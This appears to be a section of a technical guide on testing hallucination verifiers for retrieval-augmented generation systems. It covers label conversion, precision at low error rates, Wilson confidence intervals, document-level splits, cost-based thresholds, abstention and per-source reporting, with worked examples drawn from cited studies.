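The criterion can also change which verifier looks best. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared programs that look for invented or faulty citations. A different program came first when they changed how they scored citations that give wrong details for a real paper.

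### 2. Match the benchmark's labels to the criterion

A verifier that applies the team's criterion perfectly will still lose points on a benchmark whose labels follow another rule. The team should therefore convert the labels that fit its criterion and drop the rest. For a strict support test that handles refusals separately, the conversion might look like this:

| Benchmark answers | Treatment |
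|---|---|
| RAGTruth, at least one marked span | Unsupported |
| RAGTruth, reply that the passages lack the answer | Drop, and test refusals separately |
| TRIVIA+, worst label Contradicted or Not Mentioned | Unsupported |
| HaluBench, answers edited by GPT-4o | Unsupported, after checking a sample by hand |
| HaluEval, hallucinated answers | Drop, because some are supported but too general |
| OpenHalDet, hallucinations | Drop, because the labels mostly reflect truth rather than support |

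### 3. Label a local sample of real answers

The local sample should be a random selection of the system's own answers, with the passages it retrieved for them. At least two people should label each answer independently, since a single annotator misses many errors. They should also label answers that the verifier doesn't flag, which takes more work but is the only way to find the unsupported answers it missed.

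One reason to test a verifier on real answers is that hallucinations are usually far more common in benchmarks. Half the replies in Cho and colleagues' benchmark are hallucinated, but Cho and colleagues estimate a hallucination rate of 21.9% for the Korean financial chatbot in their field test. The rates for the new replies by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 3.5% and 5.2%, excluding wrong refusals and answers without evidence.

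Take the earlier example of a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.8 (it passes 80% of supported answers). If *p* is the share of unsupported answers, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*))

The table gives the results for 1,000 answers.

| Share unsupported | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Unsafe-F1 | Unsafe-F1, flag everything | Unsupported share of passed answers |
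|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 20% | 160 of 200 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 6% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 190 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 1.3% |

If 5% of answers contained errors, reviewers would find nothing wrong with five of every six answers the detector flagged. The detector would need a specificity of about 0.96 for half of its flags to be correct.

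In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the faulty citations and wrongly flagged 41% of the valid ones. Its F1 was 0.77 on a benchmark where more than half the citations were faulty. With the same error rates on documents where 2% of citations were faulty, only 4% of the citations it flagged would actually be faulty.

*HalluPeer* (2026) tested a detector on 1,161 real peer reviews, in which annotators had found 20 hallucinations. The detector caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 250 false alarms. Only about 7% of its flags were therefore correct.

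A low error rate also makes recall hard to measure. If 10% of a local sample of 200 answers are unsupported, recall depends on just 20 answers. Suppose the verifier catches 16 of them, for a recall of 0.80. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that several methods, including the Wilson interval, work well for small samples. For *x* errors caught out of *n*, the 95% Wilson interval is

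(*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

With *x* = 16 and *n* = 20, this gives (17.92 ± 4.00)/23.84, or about 0.58 to 0.92. The verifier might therefore miss anywhere from about 8% to 42% of errors.

Anglin calculates that narrowing the interval to ±0.05 at a recall of 0.80 requires about 245 unsupported answers. At a 10% error rate, the team would have to label about 2,450 answers to find that many. An interval of ±0.10 requires 61 unsupported answers, or about 610 labeled answers in total.

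The more familiar normal approximation can badly understate the uncertainty. For the recall of 20 out of 20 in *HalluPeer*, it gives an interval of zero width at 1, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples.

### 4. Keep each document on one side of the split

A team that chooses a verifier's prompt or threshold is tuning it, even if the verifier needs no training, and the answers used for tuning can't also provide a fair test. The tuning and test answers should come from different documents. RAGTruth has six answers for each context, so a random split would put answers about the same passage in both sets. A verifier could then do well on the test by learning something about that passage.

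*RAGScope* keeps all six answers together. Some of its features need word frequencies, which it calculates from the training answers alone. Cho and colleagues went further and split their data by institution. Their test documents come from South Korea's financial regulator and consumer agency, and their training documents from other bodies, such as the central bank.

Anglin recommends this kind of split when a classifier will be used on new sources, but notes it may be unnecessary otherwise. If a verifier will only check answers about the same ten manuals, what it learns about those manuals is useful.

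With only 200 labelled answers, setting half aside for testing would leave about ten unsupported ones in each half. Cross-validation uses the labels more efficiently. The team divides the documents into, say, five groups, tunes on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test group once.

Answers about the same document also provide less information than the same number of answers about different documents, because a verifier tends to succeed or fail on them together. Anglin approximates the factor by which this increases the variance as 1 + ρ(*B* − 1), where *B* is the number of answers per document and ρ measures how similar the results are within a document. With six answers per document and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 1.5 times as large and the interval is about 22% wider.

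### 5. Compare the verifier with trivial rules

The local test should include programs that flag everything, flag nothing, or guess from the answer's length or the type of task. A verifier that can't beat them may not be using the evidence. Guessing from the type of task does fairly well on RAGTruth, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors.

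Word overlap is another useful baseline. ROUGE-L, an old measure from summarization research, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. On all of RAGTruth, it had an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.798 for *RAGScope*'s fuller detector, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On business descriptions, ROUGE-L was clearly better, at 0.713 against 0.663.

### 6. Set the threshold by the cost of each error

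A missed error in a medical answer may do far more harm than an unnecessary review, while a shop's chatbot may lose more from blocking good answers. Let *u* be the probability that an answer is unsupported, *C*_FP the cost of a false alarm and *C*_FN the cost of a missed error. Flagging the answer has an expected cost of (1 − *u*)*C*_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of *uC*_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

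*u* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this threshold for computer security alerts. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1.

The formula treats correct flags as free, although someone still has to review them. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a study of heart monitoring, gives a version that includes the costs of correct decisions:

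threshold = (*C*_FP − *C*_TN) / ((*C*_FP − *C*_TN) + (*C*_FN − *C*_TP))

Suppose every review costs $2, a missed error costs $4 and correctly passing an answer costs nothing. The simple formula gives a threshold of 0.33, and the full one gives 2/(2 + 2) = 0.50.

Both formulas require calibrated probabilities, which many verifiers don't provide. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) had a language model estimate the probability that the source supported each of 6,921 claims. The claims came from RAGTruth answers that another detector had already flagged, and 1,206 of the claims were unsupported.

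The next table gives a weighted total of errors at three thresholds, calculated from their published counts, with each false alarm counting as 1. The program flags a claim if its probability of support is below the threshold.

| Cost of a missed error | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.90 | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,352 | 1,720 | 2,325 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 3,638 | 3,259 | 3,297 | 12,060 |
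| 20 | 6,178 | 4,969 | 4,377 | 24,120 |

If both errors are weighted equally, the formula gives a threshold of 0.50, but flagging nothing would have produced fewer errors. The verifier ranked answers well (AUROC 0.881), but its probabilities of support were too low, and 60% of its flags at 0.50 were wrong. Adding up the weighted errors on labelled local answers, as in this table, avoids relying on the probabilities.

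False alarms do more harm when a program acts on them automatically. Mulakkayala and colleagues' system deletes or rewrites claims that seem unsupported. Its first detector flagged 176 answers that had no marked errors, and the system then edited 83.5% of them.

The choice between verifiers also depends on whether missed hallucinations or false alarms would do more harm. In Liu, Xue and colleagues' tests on RAGTruth, two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.7%, but made different errors. Perplexity Decider, which only chooses between fixed verdicts, missed 31.5% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the other answers. The general language model gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

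If 10% of answers are unsupported, gpt-6-sol would miss about 26 fewer errors per 1,000 answers but raise about 230 more false alarms. It would be the better choice only if a missed error did more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. It also cost $10.97 to run on the 2,675 answers, compared with $0.09.

### Sending uncertain answers to a person

A system can release answers with a low risk score, block those with a high one and send the rest to a person. This is called abstention because the verifier gives no verdict on the uncertain cases.

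*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) describes a verifier with this option. The verifier splits the source and the answer into windows of 320 tokens, and two existing natural language inference models score pairs of windows. A small classifier combines the highest and average scores with the lengths of the texts and their word overlap, and a further step calibrates its output. Goswami and Kurra chose a separate threshold for each task in HaluEval, taking the one with the highest F1 among those with a precision of at least 0.70.

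They then had the system abstain on about 10% of cases. The recall figures below follow from the published precision and F1.

| Task | Cases deferred | Precision | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 10.6% | 0.712 → 0.798 | 0.776 → 0.782 | 0.85 → 0.77 |
| Question answering | 9.4% | 0.984 → 0.998 | 0.979 → 0.980 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 9.8% | 0.706 → 0.783 | 0.739 → 0.724 | 0.78 → 0.67 |

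Precision rose on all three tasks, but recall fell. Abstention alone can't explain the change, because the share of summaries flagged as hallucinated dropped from about 60% to at most 48%, while the system deferred only 10.6% of cases. It must therefore have passed some summaries it had previously flagged. Part of the gain in precision came from flagging fewer summaries, which any detector can do without a human reviewer.

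The question-answering scores are also weak evidence that the method works, because length alone almost separates the two classes in that part of HaluEval, and HALT-RAG uses length as a feature. Goswami and Kurra tested only on HaluEval, with clean and relevant source texts, and say they don't know how the system would handle noisy retrieval.

A team can instead start from the error rate it will accept among released answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) chooses the loosest threshold at which the upper end of a confidence interval for that rate stays below the target. Suppose the target is 5%, and 2 of the 100 released answers in a local sample are unsupported. The 95% Wilson interval for the error rate extends to 7%, so the team would need a stricter threshold or more labeled answers.

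### 7. Report each source separately

A verifier can score well overall and still fail on one source. *RAGScope*'s detector picked the 10% of all RAGTruth answers it rated riskiest for review, and 75% of those were unsupported. When it picked the riskiest 10% within each task instead, 84% of the selected business descriptions were unsupported, but only 47% of the question-answering responses and 46% of the summaries were.

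*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, by Ashish Sardana, compared five ready-made detectors on six sources. The detectors were Lynx, HHEM, an LLM judge, Prometheus and the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). Prometheus is a model trained to grade answers on a five-point scale. TLM combines a model's assessment of an answer with the model's token probabilities and its consistency across repeated answers. The judge and TLM both used GPT-4o mini.

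| Source | Best detectors by AUROC |
|---|---|
| FinQA (calculations from financial reports) | TLM and the judge |
| ELI5 (simple explanations) | Prometheus and TLM, though neither did very well |
| FinanceBench | TLM and the judge |
| PubMedQA | Prometheus and TLM |
| COVID-QA | TLM, then Prometheus and the judge |
| DROP | TLM, then the judge; the others were barely useful |

TLM ranked first or tied for first on every source. But Cleanlab, which sells TLM, published the comparison on its own website, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The finding that some detectors did little better than guessing on certain sources is more credible, because other studies found the same.

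The comparison also measured whether answers were correct rather than whether the passages supported them. Four of its sources come from HaluBench. Sardana left out HaluBench's other two sources, HaluEval and RAGTruth, because of "prevalent annotation errors". He also excluded Lynx's results on FinanceBench because Lynx had supposedly been trained on it, although Ravi and colleagues' training data didn't include it.

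### 8. Repeat the test when the answering model changes

A new answering model can change how often errors occur and what they look like. In RAGTruth's question-answering task, Shen found hallucinations in 51.2% of the answers by the smallest Llama 2 model and 4.4% of those by GPT-4. For a detector with a recall and specificity of 0.8, switching from that Llama 2 model to GPT-4 would lower precision from 0.81 to 0.16.

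The detector's ranking of answers may also change. Shen scored answers by how closely their sentences resembled the retrieved passages. The AUROC was 0.54 for one of the Llama 2 models but 0.24 for GPT-3.5, whose hallucinated answers tended to resemble the passages more closely than its good ones did. However, only about 11 of the GPT-3.5 test answers were hallucinated, and the method barely worked on any model.

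Better detectors seem more stable across different models' output. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a single detector based on a language model's internal activity had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93 on answers by the six models in RAGTruth. RAGTruth's training set includes answers by the same six models, though, so an unfamiliar model's answers might be harder to check. In *HalluPeer*, detectors lost little accuracy when a different model inserted the errors, but both models had followed the same instructions.

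A verifier needs a new test each time it is retrained. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained two detectors five times each, changing only the random seed, and one of the five runs failed for each detector.

Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend that, between full tests, the team regularly check a sample of the answers the system accepted automatically. Otherwise, the team may learn of missed errors only when users complain.
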